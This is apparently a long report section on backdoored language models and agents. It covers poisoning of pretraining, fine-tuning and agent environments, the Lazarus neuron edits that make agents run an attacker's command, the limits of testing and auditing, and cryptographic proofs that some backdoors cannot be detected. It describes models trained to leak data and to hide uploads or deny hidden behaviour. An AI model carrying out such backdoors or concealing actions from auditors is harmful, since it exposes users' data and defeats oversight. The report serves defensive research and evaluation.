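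Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it probably does little to weaken the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, that number had far more effect than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

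The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, which doesn't leak data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

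The later experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that making an agent take a specific action requires more poisoned text than making a model produce gibberish. For their main result, they poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens, which took about half a million short documents. They also tried much smaller amounts with the rare-string trigger. With 2,500 documents, the smallest amount, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that reliably made models produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but someone who wants an agent to take a specific action shouldn't expect 250 documents to be enough.

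The 1.4% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run. A run with twenty times as much poisoned data scored only 0.8%, which the researchers attributed to noise. Model size had a clearer effect. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poisoning, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model, with 4 billion weights, is small by current standards, and nobody has published a test at full scale.

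Half a million documents is a lot for one person to place, though perhaps not for an organised group. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, equivalent to about 0.27% of one common training set. That is more than the 0.1% in the main experiment. The estimate does not cover whether anyone would notice so many edits with the same purpose. A filter might struggle to catch the most effective poisoned documents, because they read like ordinary technical prose.

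### Poisoning after pretraining

Poisoning the web is a slow way to attack a model, and the attacker cannot control which developers collect the text. Later training uses less data and gives attackers more direct ways to plant a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on agents that learn from records of web browsing and tool use. An attacker can poison the fine-tuning examples directly or supply a base model that already has a backdoor. In the third method, called environment poisoning, the attacker tampers with the environments where an agent works while developers collect its training data.

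Environment poisoning gives an outsider a new way to try to plant a backdoor. Developers increasingly let a capable agent work on live websites, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. Someone who controls a page the agent visits may be able to influence the recordings without access to the dataset. Hostile text on that page, which would otherwise affect only one session, could then change the weights of the model trained on the recordings.

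All three routes worked on two standard sets of agent tasks. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. Four guardrail models, which screen for harmful behaviour, and one defence based on the weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks. These results are direct evidence about data leaks, whereas gibberish and planted commands are only stand-ins for them. However, the results come from benchmarks and from attacks that the researchers built themselves, and other defences might do better than these five.

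In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files used after pretraining can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Coding agents routinely run commands as part of their work, so the client can't simply refuse them all.

### Lazarus and the dormant neurons

Microsoft published another study the same week, in which the adversary needs no poisoned training data. Zeng and colleagues describe a method called Lazarus that changes a few of a model's neurons, small units that respond to patterns in its internal calculations and influence which token comes next. They altered fewer than ten dormant neurons, which barely affect the model's predictions when switched off, so that a trigger would make the model write a short command.

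If the client runs commands from the model's output, a backdoor that always produces the same command can still steal secrets the attacker doesn't know. The command can download a longer program that searches for passwords and sends them out. The number of altered neurons limits how long the command can be, but the attack can do any damage that the agent's permissions allow.

The study covered three open models with 8, 27 and 31 billion weights. Altering seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of the smallest model made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives rates of 51% to 99.5% for the other two. The commands in these tests only printed a harmless marker.

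Ordinary performance changed little. One altered version of the 27-billion-weight model solved 37 of 88 agent tasks, against 41 for the original. With one attempt per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers measured the success rates on recorded sessions. For each token of the command, they gave the model the correct earlier tokens and checked whether it predicted the next one correctly. The Hacker News reports that the smallest model also produced the command about 99% of the time when it generated text without this help, with a false trigger rate of 0.14% in one configuration. In a demonstration, an altered agent worked normally for three turns, encountered a connection error, and then downloaded and ran a program inside a test container. This shows that a complete attack is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

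Not knowing which client will run the model also makes an attack harder, because clients expect commands in different formats and a command the client can't parse does nothing. When Zeng and colleagues tried to make one alteration work across several clients, it produced the complete action 26% of the time with one familiar client, 75% with another, and 40% with an unfamiliar one.

The same study tested whether anyone could find the alterations without the original weights. The researchers gave two AI auditors 114 altered and 103 unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the altered models and wrongly flagged one unaltered model, but returned no verdict on nearly all the other unaltered ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the altered models and wrongly declared 41% of them clean. A purpose-built detector did better on a smaller test set, catching 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly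 flagging 3 of 31 unaltered ones. All the altered models were made from the same three originals with the same method, so other kinds of alteration might well go undetected.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), a companion post, emphasises that advanced agents can identify these unusual edits. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the study, is more cautious, saying in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals and that no scan can prove a model safe.

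An attacker may not need much skill. Claude Code, an AI programming agent from Anthropic, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026, using a model that newer ones have since surpassed. The researchers then spent months refining the method, testing it and developing defences, and they told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere before publishing. An attacker still needs write access to weights that a victim will use, or needs to persuade the victim to download an altered copy.

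### Evidence of real use

The Hacker News and Pogorelec both report that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus. Their articles appeared the day after Microsoft's announcement, and they report this only about Lazarus.

Matsuoka looked more widely and graded the evidence, separating controlled experiments, worrying behaviour in released systems, confirmed incidents and hypotheses. The studies by Hu, Souly, Boisvert and Zeng and their colleagues are all controlled experiments. CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1 belongs with the released systems, because the model was genuine but nobody has established intent. In public evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no case of a hidden implant that someone later activated to cause widespread destruction. This doesn't rule out much smaller attacks, such as a single data leak.

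The closest thing to a real release was a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public hub for models. Zeng and colleagues note that the model kept its normal scores on standard tests. The demonstration did not involve data theft.

None of the published accounts described here documents a criminal or government using a weight backdoor to steal data from a real victim. This is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened. An untriggered backdoor leaves no record of misuse, and a victim who discovers a leak may blame prompt injection or a stolen password, although large leaks would be harder to hide.

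Attackers also have simpler options. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports a confirmed attack on software for building AI agents. Two malicious releases of a Microsoft package stole login credentials for cloud and software-development services as soon as Python started. The malicious part was ordinary code that needed no trigger or model. While such attacks keep working, most thieves have little reason to tamper with weights. A weight backdoor would be more attractive against a victim who scans every package for malware but downloads models without checking where they came from.

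## Why clean test results do not rule out a backdoor

A company that downloads a model from a stranger will probably test it before connecting it to private data. Suppose it sends the model 100,000 prompts and sees nothing wrong. This is good evidence that the model can be trusted if the tests resemble real use, the trigger of any backdoor would appear in them, and someone would recognise the bad output. To hide a backdoor, an attacker only has to make one of these conditions false.

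### How each premise can fail

Many tests consist of short, single messages to a model with no tools. Such tests would seldom trigger the MetaBackdoor model that emailed conversations to an outsider, because it rarely did so below 500 tokens. Matsuoka points out that a trigger may also depend on a stored memory or a tool permission that the test environment lacks. The wording of test prompts can also differ from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared prompts from two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Their designers intended them to resemble attacks, but this limits what a clean score shows about ordinary use.

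Realistic prompts can still lack the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make hidden tool calls, used clean and triggered conversations with identical user requests, and only the year in the system message differed. A tester who used the wrong year could try every request without setting off the backdoor.

Including the trigger once may not be enough either. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger may have worked on only about 8% of attempts, so a tester who happened to try it once would probably have seen nothing. Ordinary safety failures are also inconsistent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that testing each prompt only a few times substantially underestimates how often a model fails. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did not eliminate the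 failures.

The tester also has to notice the bad output. The backdoor in *SilentCall* triggered an upload that the model had been trained not to mention. When shown the same tool call and its result, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. A tester who read only the backdoored model's replies could therefore miss the leak, but logging its tool calls would give them a chance of catching it. Tool-call logs wouldn't help much against secrets hidden in ordinary prose, as in TrojanStego.

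Testers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each of several models. One model produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, so the comparison depended on the definition of failure. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

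### What 100,000 clean tests establish

Suppose all three premises hold and each test input is drawn independently from real use. If the model fails on a share p of real-use inputs, the chance that all n tests come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. If the failure rate were any higher, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

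```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. For 100,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 100,000, which would allow 30 leaks in a million conversations.

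A bound this low would expose some backdoors. In the earlier calculation of expected leaks, the trigger occurred in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and worked 99% of the time. A set of 100,000 realistic tests would contain about ten triggers, and the chance of seeing no failure would be about 1 in 20,000. Most test sets are far smaller, however. AdvBench, one of the benchmarks in Kaur's comparison, has 520 prompts, and the largest set in the same review has 2,100. Kaur calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test:

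| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for finding common failures and nearly useless for finding rare ones, which seems right. A few hundred clean tests are strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but a model that fails once in 10,000 inputs would usually pass them all.

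The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces the effective number of tests to about 29%. The 100,000 tests would then count as roughly 29,000, and the bound would rise to about 1 in 10,000. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

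More seriously, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a backdoor responds to questions about dementia care phrased in a particular way, and such questions make up 1 in 10 million of the test prompts but 1 in 10 of the messages that a dementia charity receives. All 100,000 tests would come back clean about 99% of the time. The bound of 3 in 100,000 would be correct for the tester's mix of prompts, but the charity's model would leak data in up to a tenth of its conversations.

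An attacker who sends the trigger personally chooses the input deliberately, so a low failure rate in ordinary traffic doesn't predict how the model will respond to their messages. For the same reason, a failure is much more informative than a clean result. One reproducible leak shows that the model can leak, even if the prompt was strange, but any number of clean tests could all have missed the trigger.

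### Searching for an unknown trigger

Testers could give up on imitating real use and look for the trigger directly. If they know only that it is five tokens long and comes from a vocabulary of 32,000, they have to try every combination:

```
32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22 strings
at 1,000,000 tests per second: 3.4 × 10^16 seconds ≈ 1.1 billion years
```

On average, testers would find the trigger about halfway through the search. Each additional token in the trigger multiplies the search time by 32,000. The calculation also assumes that one try per string is enough, which favors the testers.

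A trigger meant for unsuspecting users, however, has to consist of ordinary words rather than a random string. A list of 10,000 common words contains about 50 million pairs, which would take 50 seconds to test at the same speed, or about six days at a more realistic 100 tests per second. Sets of three words would take two days at the faster speed and about 53 years at the slower one. Back-Reveal's longest triggers had five words, and testing every set of five would take 26,000 years even at the faster speed.

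Tests that cover the right topic may still miss a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to ordinary mentions of the books. Another responded only when a message both claimed a connection to the US federal government and asked for a policy position, so a tester who tried each condition separately would have missed it.

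The search is much shorter if part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. If a single token often does so, as in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a tester needs only tens of thousands of attempts. If the model required three correct tokens, trying every combination would take about a year at a million tests per second. But some of the other models in that study responded much less to partial triggers, and an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses in the training data for their own backdoors.

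When sampled with almost no prompt, a model may reproduce its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Testers would then have a list of candidate triggers to try and might not need to search for one. This depends on the model having memorised those examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation for a backdoor they had trained. It also wouldn't work against Lazarus, which uses no poisoned examples.

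A search is therefore worthwhile when the trigger is likely to be a common topic or when the attacker has been careless, but it offers little protection against an attacker who chooses a long random string.

### Benchmark scores and red-teaming

A high benchmark score is very weak evidence against a backdoor, because a competent attacker makes sure the model still scores well, as Zhang and Pei's backdoored agents did.

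Kaur quantifies how much a clean test result changes the odds of a backdoor. Let q₁ be the chance that a test flags a backdoored model and q₀ the chance that it flags a clean one. A clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, passing it divides the odds by nine. If it flags 90% of backdoored models and 85% of clean ones, passing it reduces the odds by only a third. An ordinary benchmark would flag almost no models of either kind for a backdoor, so passing it leaves the odds almost unchanged.

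In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, which should give a better chance of finding it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated investigator does this. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could send messages and set system prompts. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

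The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and then penalised for admitting the behaviour, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

We can put these rates into Kaur's formula. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and hires an auditor who finds 35.5% of backdoors and never accuses a clean model. A clean report would lower the company's estimate to 6.7%. With a 58% detection rate it would fall to 4.5%, and with 22.2% to 8%. The drop would be smaller if the auditor also accused clean models. AuditBench doesn't measure how often that happens, because every model in it had something to find.

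Most data-leaking backdoors would probably be harder to find than AuditBench's behaviours. Some of those, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary replies, and none required a secret string. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind today's best models, and a stronger one might do better. There was an encouraging result for one of the benchmark's more trigger-like behaviours, in which a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, but when a tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. These successes were on models given the weaker of two kinds of training against admitting their behaviour.

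### Asking the model about itself

If a tester asks a model whether it has a backdoor, a denial is weak evidence that it doesn't, because clean and backdoored models are both likely to give one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. For direct questions, the average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the models understated their harmful behaviour.

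In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) told two models with known backdoors, of 7 and 8 billion weights, what a backdoor was and what effect to look for, then asked them to name the trigger. They scored the best of up to 200 guesses per prompt by its overlap with the real trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0. After additional training on reversed examples, which ask for the prompt that would lead to a given response, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042.

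The likely reason is that models learn associations in one direction. Training teaches a backdoored model to produce the bad behaviour after the trigger, but this doesn't automatically enable it to name the trigger from a description of the behaviour. Earlier researchers had more success with reversed examples on larger models and simpler backdoors. Shen and colleagues eventually got much better answers by using reinforcement learning to reward guesses that triggered the bad behaviour, but that method changes the model's weights and requires the tester to know what the backdoor does.

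A confession isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The model gave false confessions on four of them, including a claim that it had a hidden objective.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on to make a model describe what it had learned. It produced some correct descriptions of all seven hidden behaviours they tested, but 29% of all its responses described a distinctive but incorrect behaviour, compared with 59% for an earlier method. The add-on also requires the model's weights and its fine-tuning data, and someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not have that data.

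### Detectors that use only inputs and outputs

Some researchers have built detectors for people with black-box access. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each of a model's replies back to it as the next prompt, expecting the text to drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning. They tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights, starting from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, and continuing for up to ten steps.

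The method flagged five of the six models. It succeeded on 23 of 120 combinations of model and starting prompt, whereas repeating the same prompt ten times succeeded on only one. It also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2. It flagged the backdoored version of Llama only once, so that detection is not convincing. This leaves four clear detections out of six. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but this limit was chosen after seeing the results and needs a new test.

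Hasan and Hossain also made their backdoors unusually easy to find. Malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 0.1% of the training text in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues. The planted replies were labels that named the attack, so the detector could look for keywords. A real leak would not contain such labels, and a model trained on far fewer poisoned examples might never drift towards the planted replies. The method is easy enough to run that it is worth trying on a downloaded model, but a clean result is no reason to trust the model.

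Other detectors can fail when the type of backdoor changes. BEAT was designed for backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on six models whose backdoors affected text classification. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, BEAT caught 0% to 2% of triggered ones, while random guessing would have caught about 5%. BEAT also examines inputs one at a time, so it can't detect a backdoor before deployment unless the tester happens to supply the trigger.

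Many detectors are poorly suited to finding data leaks because the leaked text changes with the victim. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pre-deployment checks focus mainly on fixed targets. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) evaluated BAIT, a detector that tries to reconstruct a fixed target text, on 125 models, three of them closed. Another detector, ICLScan, requires the tester to know the target behaviour. A backdoor that copies the user's latest message has no fixed text to reconstruct, although the address that receives the data might stay the same.

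### When the model or its settings change

Even a thorough test covers only the weights and settings that the tester used. Given the amplification that Lai and colleagues found, a model could pass every test and then become dangerous through its new owner's harmless training. Merging, which blends the weights of several models, raises the same problem because tests of the original models don't cover the blend. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment* concerns backdoors that depend on merging.

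A leak can also become possible while the weights stay the same. A company that tested a Back-Reveal model as a plain chatbot, without the two tools the attack needs, would have seen no leak. If it later added both tools, its earlier tests would not cover how the model uses them. A backdoor that responds to the year can become active without anyone changing the software, because the client puts the current date in the system message.

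A detector that works on one model may not work on another. Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the fine-tuning settings behind one hidden behaviour, and the earlier self-report method went from almost always describing the behaviour correctly to almost never. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models trained on documents about their hidden behaviour. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

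A company can at least compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from the weight files, to check that it is running the same weights it tested. Matsuoka warns that a matching hash doesn't cover the documents, start-up files, tool descriptions or client settings around the model. If any of those change, the company has to test the whole system again.

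## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain models, no feasible method can tell a backdoored version from a clean one. As in proofs about encryption, they show that anyone who could tell the two apart could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice. Most of the proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and less of the theory applies to models that write text.

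### Computational indistinguishability

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that looks random. Suppose it turns 128 random bits into 256, and someone has to decide whether a 256-bit string came from the generator or from 256 coin flips. The two sources are very different, because the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. With unlimited time, that person could run the generator on every seed and look for a match. At a trillion seeds per second, that would take about 10^19 years. If no method is much faster, the two sources are computationally indistinguishable.

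The formal definition uses a test's advantage:

```
advantage = | P(test flags a string from the generator)
            − P(test flags a string of coin flips) |
```

The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter such as the length of the seed. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and the inverse of every other fixed power of n.

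The same definition applies to models. A test's advantage is the difference between q₁, the rate at which it flags backdoored models, and q₀, the rate at which it flags clean ones. If the two rates are practically equal for every efficient test, a company whose model passes such a test learns almost nothing about whether the model has a backdoor.

### Three definitions from 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly build in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, and then sell this service to applicants.

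In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model and also returns a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input into a very similar input that gets the opposite answer. The trigger is therefore a small change that only the key's owner knows how to make. The backdoor is undetectable if the models it produces are computationally indistinguishable from those of a specified honest training procedure. How much this guarantees depends on what the auditor can see:

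| Type of undetectability | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Average results, such as accuracy on a test set |
| Black-box | The model's answers to any inputs the auditor chooses |
| White-box | The complete model, including every weight |

White-box undetectability is the strongest of these, because an auditor who has the weights can also run any black-box test. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the white-box auditor also gets the training data.

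Goldwasser and colleagues also call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing many altered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make a new one. For example, an applicant who bought one altered loan application could not use it to work out how to alter a friend's. This property protects the attacker's business of selling altered inputs, but it doesn't affect whether an auditor can detect the backdoor.

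### The proof from digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

Goldwasser and colleagues use such a scheme to add a backdoor to an existing model. The backdoored model answers exactly as the original does unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the attacker controls the answer. Black-box undetectability follows in four steps:

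1. The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
2. A tester who found an input on which they differ would therefore have a valid signature.
3. The tester doesn't have the secret key, so this would be a forgery, which no efficient method can produce except with negligible probability.
4. An efficient tester therefore almost certainly gets the same answers from both models, and identical answers can't reveal which model produced them.

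The result holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a signature on one message is not valid for another.

Requiring a valid signature gives a much firmer guarantee than using a long trigger that is hard to guess. A model that has learned a trigger often responds to fragments of it, whereas an almost correct signature fails just as a random string does.

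Anyone who can read and interpret the weights can see the signature check, as Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in their lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models*. But even such an auditor could not find an input that activates the backdoor, because the public key doesn't help in forging a signature. The auditor might know that a model had a backdoor but be unable to demonstrate what it did. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the same is true of an earlier construction for language models, in which no efficient adversary can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable.

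The proof covers only attackers who supply the trigger themselves, in a chat message or perhaps in an email that an assistant reads. Ordinary users never type a valid signature by accident, so this backdoor is useless to an attacker who wants it to activate when a caregiver mentions dementia. Every black-box undetectable backdoor has this limit, because if ordinary conversations activated it at any appreciable rate, a tester who sampled enough similar conversations would activate it too.

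### White-box proofs for random features

To defeat an auditor who reads the weights, an attacker has to make the weights themselves look right. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, an older and much simpler way to train a classifier. The classifier has one hidden layer, whose weights the software draws at random and never changes. Training sets only the weights that combine the hidden layer's results:

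```
h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )
```

The input x is a list of numbers. The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the matching random weight in gᵢ. The bᵢ are random shifts, and training sets the wᵢ.

The attacker leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers. The weights gᵢ look like draws from a normal distribution, but along one secret direction they cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Because of the spacing, adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-cycles. This changes the sign of each term in the sum, and therefore the classifier's answer.

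To prove that nobody can detect this backdoor, the researchers suppose that an efficient detector exists. Someone with a batch of random vectors, either normal or pancake-shaped, could then find out which kind they had by training a classifier with them and running the detector on it. But an earlier theorem shows that telling the two kinds apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the distance from a grid point to its nearest neighbour. If such problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, the detector can't exist.

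A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. It depends on a different assumption, that sparse principal component analysis is hard. That problem is to find a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which noisy data vary unusually much.

The attacker activates the random-feature backdoor by adding a secret vector to an input. Anyone who sees the input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the vector, then use it to activate the backdoor on other inputs.

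The white-box proofs are also narrow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) observes that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution gives the attacker an exact target to imitate. Nobody has a comparable description of a clean language model's trained weights.

The 2022 definition also doesn't require the key to be useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the key isn't useful in the random Fourier feature construction, because an outsider without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (inputs designed to mislead the model) than the backdoor provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still stands, but an attacker would have little reason to plant a backdoor that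 gives them no advantage over everyone else. The criticism doesn't apply to the signature construction.

### A backdoor in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues went on to construct a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage, in networks with many layers. The networks must meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a table of random, normally distributed weights that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
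- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in what they receive can't cause a very large change in the output, and a large change can't disappear.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

This backdoor lets the attacker make a large change to any input while leaving the output almost the same. The resulting adversarial examples differ from those in the loan classifier, where a tiny change to the input reverses the answer. Two different inputs with nearly equal outputs form a collision, and collisions could cause false matches in a system that compares images by their outputs.

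The key is a list of +1s and −1s that the first layer compresses almost to zero, so adding it to an input barely affects anything that follows. The attacker chooses the list first and then generates a layer to fit it. Finding a list as good as the attacker's in an honest random layer is infeasible under standard lattice assumptions. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power who found a suitable list could not tell whether someone had planted it, because an honest random layer very probably has such lists too.

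"Statistically undetectable" here means that no test, however long it runs, can have an advantage greater than roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers (n) into a thousand (m), that limit is about 0.03. An auditor judging one model with even odds of being backdoored would then be right at most about 51.6% of the time.

The guarantee is stronger than white-box undetectability because it holds against auditors with unlimited computing power, but weaker because the auditor's remaining advantage is small rather than negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to achieving that advantage by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights. The total tends to be very slightly lower in a backdoored model. In the example above, an auditor would need thousands of independently backdoored models from the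 same source to see the difference clearly.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments are preliminary. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so a network can meet the three constraints and still learn something. But √(256/784) is 0.57, which is far too large to guarantee that nobody could detect the backdoor. The researchers leave a precise estimate for such cases to future work.

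In a second experiment, on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, they compared the planted key with the best alternatives that three search algorithms could find. The first layer compressed the key to a value 200 to 400 million times smaller than those of the alternatives. But they say the statistical guarantee no longer holds for keys this strong. They think it plausible that only tests too slow to be practical could detect such a backdoor, but they haven't proved it. So neither experiment combines a strong backdoor with a useful guarantee that nobody can detect it.

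### Obfuscated language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of models by assuming that even honest developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data.

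The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, this technique makes their obfuscated versions computationally indistinguishable. In this scheme, an honest developer trains a model, converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a neural network. A dishonest developer does the same but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

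The backdoor opens when the input contains a seed from which a pseudorandom generator produces a string stored in the model. If the stored string was chosen at random, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the backdoor can never open. The model then behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. If the stored string is instead output from the generator, the backdoor can open. An auditor could detect this change only by distinguishing the generator's output from random strings, which the generator is designed to prevent. The model with a working backdoor is therefore indistinguishable from the clean one.

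For language models, the researchers combine an honest model and a malicious one in the same obfuscated program. The attacker uses steganography to hide the seed in an ordinary-looking prompt. When the program finds the seed, the malicious model writes the answer. Unlike the collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues, this backdoor could leak data directly, because the malicious model can do anything a language model can. This version omits the digital signature that the researchers use elsewhere, so they don't claim that it is non-replicable.

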